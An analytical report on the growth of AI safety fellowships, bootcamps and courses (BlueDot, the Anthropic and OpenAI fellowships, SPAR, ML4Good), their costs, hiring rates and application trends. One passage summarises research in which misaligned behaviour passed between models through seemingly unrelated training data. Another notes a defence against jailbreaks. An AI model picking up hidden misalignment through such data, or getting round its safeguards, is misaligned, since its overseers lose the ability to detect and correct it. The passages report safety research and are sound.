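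Growth after 2024 is harder to establish. Depending on the true figure for 2022, BlueDot Impact had trained between 4,800 and 5,500 people by the end of 2024. If the total is now only a little over 10,000, it trained roughly 4,500 to 5,200 people in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026. That would be about 2,500 a year, fewer than in 2024 and half the 5,000 it had forecast for 2025.

This may be too pessimistic. "Over 10,000" could mean 12,000, which would be enough to keep up the 2024 pace. The yearly figures might also count course enrolments while the running total counts people. BlueDot Impact says most people start with its AGI strategy course and then specialise, so many take more than one. The timeline has no comparable figure for 2025, only the money BlueDot raised that year, its plans for San Francisco and the start of monthly courses.

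BlueDot's courses have also become shorter. The main course took about 60 hours in early 2024, while the current ones take 25 to 40, and people can finish one in a week. The totals probably exclude students at the roughly 100 local groups that teach BlueDot's curricula themselves.

In September 2025, two days after giving his 70 percent estimate for MATS, Kidd wrote that Josh Landes had shared a growth rate of 4.7-fold a year for BlueDot's applications. At that rate, applications would increase 22-fold in two years. Kidd gave no totals or dates and didn't explain how Landes had calculated the rate.

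Landes's figure is plausible, but it may mostly reflect more frequent course launches rather than more people wanting to work on AI safety. A program that moves from one launch every four or five months to one a month has four to five times as many launches. If each launch drew as many applications as before, yearly applications would rise by about as much as Landes's figure. BlueDot's timeline dates its monthly courses to 2025, the year Kidd passed on the figure.

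## Fellowships run by AI companies

MATS, GovAI and BlueDot mostly train people for jobs at other organisations, whereas an AI company that runs a fellowship can hire the people it trains. Anthropic started a safety fellowship in 2025, and OpenAI followed in 2026.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows would work full-time for six months with a mentor from the company, and Anthropic hoped each would write a paper as first or joint first author. They were not employees, did not work from Anthropic's offices and used only publicly available models. The pilot formalized the company's existing work with outside collaborators. Anthropic had completed about a dozen such projects in the previous year and later hired some of the collaborators.

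| Start | Deadline | Fellows | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 10–15 planned | – |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 17 August 2025 | 32 | about 2,000 |
| May 2026 | 12 January 2026 | – | – |
| July 2026 | 12 January and 26 April 2026 | – | – |
| Late September or October 2026 | rolling | – | – |
| January 2027 | 18 October 2026 | – | – |

The August 2025 deadline comes from Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025*. Applicant counts are available only for the same round. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) reports that one of the university's students was among 32 people chosen from 2,000 applicants. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for applicants, reports 32 participants and more than 2,000 applications, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6 percent. Both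 counts probably come from the same announcement, so they don't really confirm each other.

Anthropic does not seem to have published the size of any 2026 cohort, but these cohorts must have been larger than the earlier ones. By autumn 2026, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. If the pilot went to plan, the first two cohorts had 42 to 47 fellows in total, which leaves more than 150. That is an average of nearly 80 per cohort if they all started in May and July, or a little over 50 if the total already included the autumn cohort.

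The terms changed as well:

| | Pilot, 2025 | 2026 cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Stipend for the whole term | about $55,000 | about $65,000 |
| Research budget per month | about $10,000 | about $15,000 for compute, plus other expenses |
| Research budget for the whole term | about $60,000 | about $60,000, plus other expenses |

The weekly stipend rose 83 percent to $3,850, but the term is shorter, so a fellow earns only about a fifth more in total. The new weekly rate was about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026, although MATS also covers housing and meals.

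Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and its pilot was already open to people "regardless of their level of previous experience". People can apply without these credentials, but may find it much harder to get in. The *Roadmap* guide estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time, paid safety fellowship has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or the equivalent. The student at Virginia Tech was a doctoral researcher already working on safe decision-making in language models.

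In spring 2026, Anthropic extended the program beyond safety. A posting for the July cohort lists five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By September, the economics and societal impacts workstream had become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, which USC Viterbi (2026), a university careers service, describes as focused on economics and policy.

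### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Constellation

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, a mentor at the company and credits for OpenAI's models. They should produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The priority topics include safety evaluation, privacy, the oversight of agents and severe misuse. OpenAI invited social scientists as well as computer scientists to apply.

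Fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems. With credits alone, they can send a model questions and study its answers, but they can't examine its internal activations or find out how OpenAI trained it. That kind of research requires models with public weights. Anthropic's pilot had the same restriction, and its 2026 fellows still mainly use public tools.

OpenAI closed applications on 3 May and promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. It gave the stipend amount only in the application form, and the numbers of applicants and fellows do not seem to be public.

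Google DeepMind does not appear to run a comparable program. The *Roadmap* guide, which came out after OpenAI's announcement, lists only Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellowships among those run by companies trying to build human-level AI. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes paying for outside research as a wider trend among major developers. Google DeepMind's researchers do mentor fellows at MATS, as do researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS's totals already include those fellows, so counting only company programs understates how much of the field's supervision comes from companies.

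Constellation does much of the practical work for both the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes it as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. As the official recruiting partner for Anthropic's program, Constellation manages the applications and interviews, and it runs the Berkeley workspace where many of the fellows work. OpenAI's fellows can work in the same building, and OpenAI directs applicants' questions to a Constellation address, but it hasn't said whether Constellation also helps choose the fellows.

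Constellation also runs its own programs, including an incubator for new organisations and a visiting fellowship for people who already work in AI safety. Its main training program is Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists Astra's stipend as $8,400 a month, about half of what Anthropic pays.

Sharing a building puts fellows in daily contact with people from other organisations, which probably helps those who don't get an offer from the company that trained them. The programs' separate totals don't show how many people apply to both Astra and the Anthropic program. Constellation handles applications for both, so it may be able to count them, but it does not seem to have published a figure.

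### Do the programs serve the field or the company?

When it launched the pilot, Anthropic argued that the problems ahead required "a broader pool of researchers" and that many talented engineers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. The fellowship was meant to provide the money, computing power and experienced supervision they lacked. Anthropic's announcement listed 14 potential mentors, including Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI.

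Much of what the fellows produced is useful outside Anthropic. One group studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those sequences. The second model also came to prefer owls, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same base model. This matters to any developer that trains one model on another's output. Other fellows released open-source tools for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer.

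Some of the work also benefited Anthropic directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key component of the safeguards on its models.

Some of the mentoring in these fellowships might have happened without them. An Anthropic researcher who mentors a company fellow might otherwise have mentored one through MATS or worked informally with an outside collaborator. But the number of MATS mentors kept growing quickly while Anthropic's program expanded, so there is no sign that the program drew many mentors away from MATS. This comparison is rough because most of the new MATS mentors may have come from outside Anthropic.

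In the trade press, by contrast, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) presents the program as "an entry point to the AI industry" at a time when companies are competing for researchers. Rumage does not mean this as a criticism, and describes Anthropic as betting that it can find talent among people whom the usual hiring process overlooks.

Anthropic's wording has moved toward this view. For the pilot, Anthropic sought people who were excited about doing safety research full-time after the fellowship, without saying where. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it also wanted applicants who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". At that point, Anthropic still said the program's purpose was to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent. By the spring posting, it said the purpose was to foster "AI research and engineering talent",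 and that sentence did not mention safety.

Anthropic has never guaranteed fellows a job, but it has published several figures for how many it hires:

| When published | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | more than 40% | First-cohort fellows who joined Anthropic |
| For the January 2026 deadline | over 40% | Fellows in previous cohorts who received a full-time offer |
| Spring 2026 | 25–50% | Fellows in previous cohorts who received a full-time offer |
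| Autumn 2026 | over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts who joined Anthropic to work on AI safety |

The earliest figure appears in a saved copy of Anthropic's page, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. Both figures above 40 percent probably cover only the pilot, because the second cohort had only just started or was about to start. In a group of 10 to 15, more than 40 percent could be as few as five to seven people. The later range of 25 to 50 percent suggests that rates differed between cohorts. If 25 percent was the second cohort's rate, Anthropic made about eight offers to that cohort's 32 fellows. The 35 percent figure would mean at least 15 to 17 hires from the first two cohorts combined.

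These numbers show that the fellowship is an important way into Anthropic, but not whether the field gained or lost by it. The field gains when someone leaves ordinary software engineering to work on safety at Anthropic, but a fellow who would otherwise have joined an independent safety group has only changed employer. When a program admits 32 people out of about 2,000, many of them probably had other options. Anthropic says it has also helped "many more" fellows into safety work elsewhere, but it gives no number. Constellation reports that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so independent programs also send people to the companies.

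An Anthropic fellow who uses the whole compute budget costs about $125,000 in stipend and computing over four months. If 35 percent of fellows join the company, that is roughly $360,000 per recruit, before counting benefits, mentors' time or any fees Constellation charges. This would be a lot to pay for recruitment alone, although Rumage notes that some companies offer top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic probably values both the research and the chance to watch a candidate work for four months. The pilot fits the company's original case for the program fairly well, but the 2026 program, with its engineering tracks and preference for people who want to work at Anthropic, looks more like recruitment.

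OpenAI's fellowship has drawn a different criticism. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) argues that it has outside researchers work on safety "at arm's length from the company" instead of rebuilding the safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved. OpenAI broke up its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI-readiness team that October and its mission alignment team in February 2026. It announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation that covered the first two of these closures. The timing is only weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the investigation, since OpenAI can't have arranged a program with mentors and a workspace in a few hours, though it could have chosen the day. There is a stronger case that the fellowship can't replace an in-house team, because temporary researchers without internal access can't, for example,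 test a model before its release. The fellows could still add to the field's research, but OpenAI has published too little for anyone to judge whether they will.

### Which places count as safety training

A company's fellowship counts toward the growth of AI safety training only to the extent that its fellows do supervised safety research or policy work. That depends on each fellow's project, and the names of the program and the company are poor guides to it.

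| Program or track | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI safety | Yes |
| Anthropic: AI security | Mostly; protecting models from theft or misuse counts, but general bug-hunting is a borderline case |
| Anthropic: economics and policy | Partly; policy on AI risks counts, but research on productivity doesn't |
| Anthropic: reinforcement learning, and systems and performance | Only when the project is about safety |
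| Anthropic Residency | Yes, when the project is about safety |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | Mostly not |
| Claude Corps | No |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Yes |

Anthropic ran its safety and security tracks in partnership for the May and July 2026 cohorts because the two fields are closely related. In the fellows' best-known security project, they built agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. The project is hard to classify because it is ordinary security research that also provides evidence of what criminals could do with AI systems.

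Reinforcement learning and systems engineering are harder to count as safety training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want, which could make the model safer or just more capable. Systems work mostly makes models faster and cheaper to run. Someone trained in either field may later move into safety, but so may someone in any other machine-learning job.

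The newest programs use the word "fellow" even more broadly. The Residency, for which Anthropic took applications until 22 November 2026, offers professors, founders and senior engineers six weeks to six months of mentored research, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It is for people who want to move into AI safety, so all but its shortest placements fit the definition. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* is a four-month position for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others, who use internal tools to test and improve Claude's abilities in their own fields. Some may choose safety questions, but the position doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes a program that will place 1,000 fellows in American nonprofits for a year to help those organizations use Claude. Counting them as safety fellows would make Anthropic's contribution about six times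 as large, even though the program doesn't train safety researchers.

Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by track. Applications would also be hard to divide, because since spring 2026 the company has considered each candidate for all five tracks by default. Only the 42 to 47 places in the first two cohorts are clearly safety training. The total of more than 200 appears on a page about safety research, so it may exclude the other tracks, but the page doesn't specify. If it includes them, the number of safety places is between those two figures, probably closer to 200, because the May cohort came before the expansion and the July cohort was only partly open to the new tracks.

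## Independent fellowships and regional bootcamps: counting the places

Anthropic took more than a year and a half to reach 200 fellows. SPAR, a part-time program that student groups started and the nonprofit Kairos now runs, took on 309 people in autumn 2025 alone, according to Kairos. Independent programs added places fastest in remote, part-time work, so any total for the field depends heavily on whether it includes those places.

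### SPAR and the in-person fellowships

Kairos has run SPAR since spring 2025, as agucova (2024) announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*. SPAR calls its fellows mentees. Their number is known exactly only for autumn 2025, but it can be roughly estimated for two other rounds from the number of projects.

| SPAR round | Projects | Mentees |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | a little over 40 | 100–160 (estimate) |
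| Autumn 2025 | 80 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | over 130 | about 500 (estimate) |
| Autumn 2026 | – | well over 500 (expected) |

For autumn 2025, SPAR (2025) advertised nearly twice as many projects as in the previous round and expected to accept over 200 people. It ended up with 309, or about 3.9 mentees per project. At the same ratio, the spring 2026 round would have had about 500. SPAR says it found the extra projects that spring without changing its admission bar for mentors. For autumn 2026, Kairos (2026) expected "well over 500 mentees" and said the program had grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, which implies a starting size of a little over 100.

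SPAR therefore had between 400 and 500 places in 2025 and about 1,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure is too high if mentors took fewer people per project that spring.

SPAR could grow this fast because an extra mentee costs it very little. It pays no stipend and needs no housing or office. In January 2026, Kairos had only three staff, who also ran a program for organisers of university groups. The projects take 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and SPAR tells applicants that many successful mentees had no research experience. Kairos has since received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. It now wants to hire research managers to support newer mentors and to stop minimising costs such as computing. This will probably make each place more expensive.

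In-person fellowships are much smaller. Pivotal runs a nine-week program in London, where each fellow meets weekly with an outside mentor and with one of Pivotal's research managers. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Its eighth cohort, planned for summer 2026, has about 25 places (Pivotal, 2026). Two cohorts of that size would make about 50 places in 2026. Fellows with strong projects can stay for up to six more months, which uses money, desks and mentors' time without adding any places. About 90 percent of those who sought an extension in the previous cohort got one.

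The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's second spring fellowship, in 2026, offered up to 15 places in Harvard Square. For the ten weeks, each fellow got $8,000, housing, weekday meals and up to $10,000 of computing. Stipends and computing for 15 fellows could therefore cost $270,000, before housing, meals and staff. That expense helps explain why a program like this can't grow fivefold in two years.

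ERA's fellowship in Cambridge, England, also lasts ten weeks. Its tracks for winter 2027 are technical safety, governance and technical governance (ERA, 2026). ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* show that it ran at least two cohorts in 2026. ERA accepted 31 people in 2023, so two cohorts of that size would provide about 60 places.

Constellation's Astra fellowship started two cohorts in 2026. According to Weronika Zurek (2026), a fellow there in the first half of the year, one ran from January to June and the other from September to February 2027.

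| Program | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Format and location | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | – | 400–500 | about 1,000 | Part-time, remote, 3 months | Estimated from Kairos and SPAR |
| Pivotal | 15 | 38 | about 25 per cohort | In person, 9 weeks, London | Pivotal |
| ERA | – | – | – | In person, 10 weeks, Cambridge, England | ERA |
| Astra | – | – | – | In person, 5 months, Berkeley | Constellation |
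| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | – | – | up to 15 in spring | In person, 10 weeks, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Its call for applications |
| LASR Labs | – | – | – | In person, technical research, London | – |
| AI Safety Camp | – | – | – | Part-time, remote team projects | – |
| ARENA | 10–15 in person, 20–40 online (one round, planned) | – | – | Bootcamp, about 4 weeks, London | ARENA |

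A dash means the total is missing, not that the program had no fellows that year. Pivotal is the only program here with firm totals for both 2024 and 2025, and its 2.5-fold growth does not show how much the others grew. The most important missing totals are those for Astra, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp, because Astra's fellows stay for five months and the other two programs are long-standing.

### How an ML4Good bootcamp works

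ML4Good runs short residential bootcamps in many countries. It began in France in 2022 as a project of the group EffiSciences. Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time staff, told Gergő Gaspar in a 2025 interview that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp was the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time.

A typical camp receives 130 to 150 applications. The staff interview about 40 people for 15 minutes each and choose about 20. They added the interview after language models made written applications harder to judge, and they use it mainly to ask about motivation and plans. Those who get in prepare for 10 to 20 hours. For a camp in Singapore, this meant reading the first three chapters of an online textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas* (*Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, 2025).

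The camp lasts eight days, spanning nine calendar dates. It has at least one teacher and two to four assistants. The technical track involves a lot of coding, some of it adapted from ARENA's material, but also covers governance and an overview of the field. Participants spend an afternoon on the research literature and two and a half days on a project. The last days also include career planning and one-on-one mentoring. Tuition, food and accommodation are free, and participants pay for travel unless they need help.

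ML4Good added a governance track in July 2025 with a ten-day camp that required no technical knowledge (ML4Good, *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, 2025). Oliveira said about 40 percent of the camp's curriculum came from the technical camps. The rest included the history of the European Union's AI Act, other approaches to regulation around the world, and practice explaining AI risks to lawmakers and the public.

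An average camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. The cheapest camp for 20 people cost €22,000, and one for 26 people cost about €40,000. Staff are the largest expense, followed by the venue. One place at the Boston fellowship costs about as much as ten places at a camp, although a camp lasts only eight days and produces no original research.

Participants mostly get direction and contacts. Someone who had just attended the 2025 camp in France commented on *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* that it had given them a specific, step-by-step plan for contributing to the field, which they had lacked before. People who enjoyed a camp are more likely to write about it, so this is better evidence of what the organisers aim for than of how often they succeed.

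ML4Good's geographic growth is easy to follow:

| Time | Countries with a camp so far |
|---|---|
| 2022 | France |
| 2024 | France, Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom, Brazil |
| Spring 2025 | The same five, plus Colombia and Italy |
| September 2025 | The same seven, plus Singapore |

The number of camps is harder to track. ML4Good used to organise them one at a time, but it had just become a full-time operation when Oliveira joined. It planned 12 camps for 2025, with about 240 places in total. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) recorded a grant of £114,504 for the camps. For 2026, ML4Good (2026) advertised "four more" European camps between 2 September and 27 October, and expected to add one in East Asia. The four European camps had about 80 places, split evenly between the technical and governance tracks. These figures leave out camps held earlier in 2026, so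 they don't show whether ML4Good matched the number it had planned for 2025.

### Growth by region

Nearly all the in-person fellowships in the table are in London, Berkeley or Cambridge (England or Massachusetts). A commenter on Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) objects that discussions of talent usually concern people in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and that the few programs open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. The second claim is slightly too strong, since GovAI accepts policy applicants from anywhere and can sponsor visas. But the Boston fellowship, for example, requires a US work permit.

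| Region | Program | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | ML4Good in Brazil (from 2024) and Colombia (from 2025) | about 20 per camp |
| Southeast Asia | ML4Good in Singapore, September 2025 | about 20, if typical |
| East Asia | ML4Good, expected in 2026 | about 20, if it went ahead |
| Australia | Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, early 2026 | "a small group" |
| Africa | – | – |
| India | – | – |

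The empty rows for Africa and India are gaps in this count and should not be read as evidence that nobody runs programs there.

Camps cost less to run in Latin America. Oliveira said that renting a venue was very expensive in the United Kingdom and much cheaper in Brazil or Colombia. A funder who wants to introduce as many people as possible to AI safety can get more places there for the same money. The Singapore camp was probably the first in Asia, according to a participant who was not completely sure.

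Australia has a longer program, the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship (2025). Its 2026 round was to run for ten weeks, seven of them in person between 10 January and 1 March. Fellows were to work out where they could contribute and do a project that demonstrated their potential. The organisers also wanted to run a Melbourne cohort, but only if enough people applied.

Most of this regional growth is at the entry level. Someone who finishes a camp in Bogotá or Singapore and wants months of supervised research will often have to move abroad or work remotely. Singapore's AI safety institute fully funded a fellow in ERA's summer 2026 cohort. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, the previous summer's cohort included Chris Leong, who had helped build the Sydney fellowship. Both places count toward Cambridge's total, although they drew on Singapore's funding and Australia's existing community.

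Remote programs reach a wider range of countries than in-person ones. SPAR's 309 mentees in autumn 2025 came from 55 countries. These figures don't show how many lived outside North America and Europe, but a single remote round could easily have included more people from some countries than all in-person fellowships combined.

### Zurek's estimate of the total

In spring 2026, Zurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Zurek also counted roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that their graduates numbered in the mid-hundreds each year. The first estimate appears in a discussion of technical careers, so it may not include the governance fellows. If it doesn't, the combined total would be about 2,500 to 3,000.

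Zurek attributed the estimate to a forthcoming study of fellowships. That study does not seem to have come out by early December 2026, so there is no public list of the programs it covers or explanation of how it handles missing cohort sizes. Zurek had been in the field for only four months but had asked several more experienced people for feedback, including Kidd. The estimate is best checked by adding up the programs whose size is known or can be guessed:

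| Program | Likely to finish in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | about 1,000 | Two rounds, both partly estimated |
| MATS | about 300 | About 185 in two cohorts, plus an autumn cohort of up to 120 |
| Anthropic | 140–190 | Total since 2025, minus the pilot and perhaps the autumn 2026 cohort |
| GovAI | about 100 | Planned |
| ERA | about 60 | Two cohorts of the 2023 size |
| Pivotal | about 50 | Two cohorts of about 25 |
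| IAPS | 28 | Named fellows |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | up to 15 | Spring cohort only |
| Sum | about 1,700 | |

Another 300 to 800 people would have to come from other programs, which is plausible. The sum leaves out Astra, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp. *Fellowships List*, a directory for students and early-career professionals, includes more than 60 fellowships in AI safety, governance and neighbouring fields such as biosecurity. If about 50 remain after removing those in the table, they would need to average only 6 to 16 graduates each. Some of the 50 would not count as AI safety programs, but the three missing programs could make up for that.

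The governance guess is also reasonably plausible. If "mid-hundreds" means about 500, GovAI and IAPS account for a quarter of it. The other 13 to 18 programs would need 20 to 30 graduates each, close to the size of the IAPS cohort. But if the main estimate covers only technical fellows, GovAI and IAPS don't count toward it, and the programs outside the table would have to supply 430 to 930 people.

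Without SPAR, the known programs total only 700 to 750 graduates. If the estimate of 2,000 counted only full-time fellowships, the remaining programs would need at least 1,250 graduates, about four times as many as MATS had. The estimate therefore almost certainly includes part-time remote programs. SPAR alone makes up 40 to 50 percent of it, and AI Safety Camp would add to the part-time share.

SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Measured against a 40-hour week, a thousand SPAR places are equivalent to 125 to 500 full-time places of the same length. Converting SPAR's places this way brings the total for the programs in the table to the equivalent of roughly 800 to 1,250 full-time places. Part-time participants also need much less of a mentor's attention and each produce less research.

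Double counting also inflates the total. Jazon Szabo, an ERA fellow in summer 2026, had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS, though perhaps in earlier years. SPAR probably causes more double counting than the full-time fellowships, because someone can finish its spring round in May and start a full-time fellowship in June.

Dates cause smaller errors. A count of people finishing in 2026 should exclude the OpenAI fellowship and Astra's second 2026 cohort, which both end in February 2027, but include MATS's first autumn cohort, which was due to end on 4 December 2026. Dropouts would lower the total further, particularly at SPAR, where leaving is easy and participants have no stipend or housing to lose.

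### New programs, larger cohorts and more cohorts

Between 2025 and 2026, programs that already existed added most of the places that can be counted.

| Source of growth | Example | Places added, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rounds | SPAR | 500–600 |
| Larger cohorts | GovAI | about 20 |
| An extra cohort | MATS, autumn 2026 | up to 120 |
| Larger cohorts or more of them | Pivotal | about 12 |

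A program can add cohorts and enlarge them at the same time. GovAI added 45 places in 2025. A third cohort of the old size would account for 18 of them, and larger cohorts for the other 27. ML4Good relied much more on extra camps, keeping each at about 20 people as it moved into new countries. Kairos did something similar with the career workshops it took over in 2026, planning six of about 30 people each between June and November.

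New programs made a smaller difference to the 2026 total, and many serve people other than beginners in technical research. The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation launched in 2026, trains generalists who might go on to run programs or manage operations. The MATS Residency, whose first intake is in early 2027, is for experienced researchers. It offers up to 30 places a year, each lasting 6 to 24 months, so 30 residents could spend as much time on research as several times that number of ordinary MATS fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation started a fellowship for doctoral students in 2025. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 people in its second cohort.

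New programs look more important over a longer period. Anthropic's fellowship did not exist in 2024, and by autumn 2026 it had trained more people than Pivotal had in its first seven cohorts. This count is also most likely to miss small new programs. If most of the 300 to 800 graduates needed to reach Zurek's estimate came from programs that started after 2024, new programs could have contributed nearly as much as SPAR's expansion.

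A few programs cut back. Astra had only two fellows in its fieldbuilding track in early 2026 and dropped the track for the next cohort, and the Generator Residency took its place. The Future of Life Institute, which has funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, accepted no fellowship applications in autumn 2026. The institute's *Fellowships* describes this as a pause to reassess the program's direction. The institute's fellows hold university positions for years at a time, so the pause removes academic funding rather than short training places. None of the programs in the first table of places is known to have closed, but the figures here would miss a small program that stopped announcing new rounds.

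## Did applications jump after reasoning models and agents?

Applications to MATS and GovAI did not visibly jump after the first reasoning models came out, and both programs grew fastest before then. The evidence for a jump in 2026 is better. Applications to SPAR rose 2.5-fold between its spring and autumn rounds that year, and Kairos reports that many people said recent events in AI prompted their interest.

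### Releases and application windows

People apply to these programs about one to six months before a cohort starts. Those who started MATS in January 2025, for example, had applied by early October 2024. Testing whether a release prompted more people to apply therefore requires comparing its date with application deadlines, not start dates.

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | First reasoning model open to the public |
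| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model that anyone could download |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code, preview | Anthropic's coding agent |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex, preview | OpenAI's coding agent |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code, general release | Same agent, no longer a preview |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stronger model for agents |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Stronger again |
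| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Much better at finding and exploiting security flaws |

At the start of 2025, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that he could get an undergraduate-level research report from AI with a short prompt, which no AI system could have produced a year earlier. A year later, in GovAI's next report, he described people with no technical background building complex software with products like Claude Code.

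Progress was faster still in early 2026. A model's 50 percent task horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. *My reactions to "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)"* recounts that in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected horizons to reach about 24 hours by December. Six weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

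The next table puts the application windows in the same order. Growth is relative to the same season a year earlier.

| Window closed | Round | Applications | Growth | Latest release in the list above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2024 | MATS summer 2024 | 1,184 | 157% | None |
| 11 August 2024 | GovAI winter 2025 | – | – | None |
| 6 October 2024 | MATS winter 2024–25 | 878 | 105% | o1-preview |
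| 5 January 2025 | GovAI summer 2025 | – | – | o1-preview |
| 18 April 2025 | MATS summer 2025 | 1,454 | 23% | Claude Code, preview |
| 20 August 2025 | SPAR autumn 2025 | – | – | Claude Code, general release |
| 2 October 2025 | MATS winter 2026 | 1,296 | 48% | Claude Code, general release |
| 14 January 2026 | SPAR spring 2026 | 2,400 | – | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 18 January 2026 | MATS summer 2026 | 2,210 | 52% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
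| 7 June 2026 | MATS autumn 2026 | – | – | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 12 July 2026 | GovAI winter 2027 | – | – | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Mid-2026 | SPAR autumn 2026 | 6,000 | – | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 6 September 2026 | MATS winter 2027 | – | – | Claude Mythos Preview |

The summer 2024 date, which MATS moved back from 24 March, comes from its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The two early GovAI dates come from Ogar (2024), *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)*, and Ogar (2024), *Centre for the Governance of AI Summer Fellowship 2025 (stipend of £11,000)*, both on Opportunity Desk, a website that lists scholarships.

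From 2025 on, reasoning models and agents were released so often that every application window closed within a few months of a release. Any rise in applications in those rounds will therefore seem to follow a release, whatever caused it. The period around o1-preview offers the clearest test because o1-preview was the first reasoning model.

### MATS after o1-preview

MATS opened applications for winter 2024–25 on 11 September 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview the next day. When applications closed on 6 October, MATS had 878 completed applications, the fewest of the five rounds beginning with summer 2024.

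Winter rounds draw fewer applications than summer rounds, but the winter 2024–25 round was low even for a winter. The winter 2023–24 round drew 93 percent as many applications as the summer before it, and the winter 2026 round drew 89 percent. At those ratios, winter 2024–25 would have drawn about 1,055 to 1,100 applications.

Still, 24 days is a short time to try a new model, decide to change career and finish a long application. Applicants to Neel Nanda's stream could not have been influenced at all, because it closed before the general window opened. The round is good evidence against an immediate rush but weak evidence against a slower effect.

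The application window that closed on 18 April 2025 is a better test. By then o1-preview had been out for seven months and DeepSeek R1 for three. R1 had reached a far wider public than o1-preview, and DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's US download chart within days of R1's release. Claude Code had been available as a preview for almost eight weeks. Yet summer applications grew 23 percent, the slowest same-season growth on record.

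The count of 1,454 may not include early applicants. MATS ran an extra round for summer 2025, which closed on 24 November 2024, for people with a strong reason to think they couldn't take part otherwise. It expected most people to wait for the regular round, which was due to open in January, but Kidd announced that round only on 20 March.

### Four explanations of the growth

There are at least four ways applications could have grown, and they predict different patterns:

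- A step after a release would put the next window or two clearly above the earlier trend, and later rounds would stay at the new level.
- Steady compounding would give about the same percentage growth every year.
- Growth that speeds up would give a higher percentage each year.
- Growth that follows the supply of places would raise applications roughly in proportion to places.

The MATS application figures don't fit an immediate jump after o1-preview or R1. They fit a jump after coding agents better, because growth rose to 48 percent in October 2025 and 52 percent in January 2026, the first two application windows after Claude Code's general release. But a delayed response to reasoning models would produce the same pattern, because someone impressed by o1-preview in late 2024 might spend a year reading, taking a course and doing a small project before applying to MATS.

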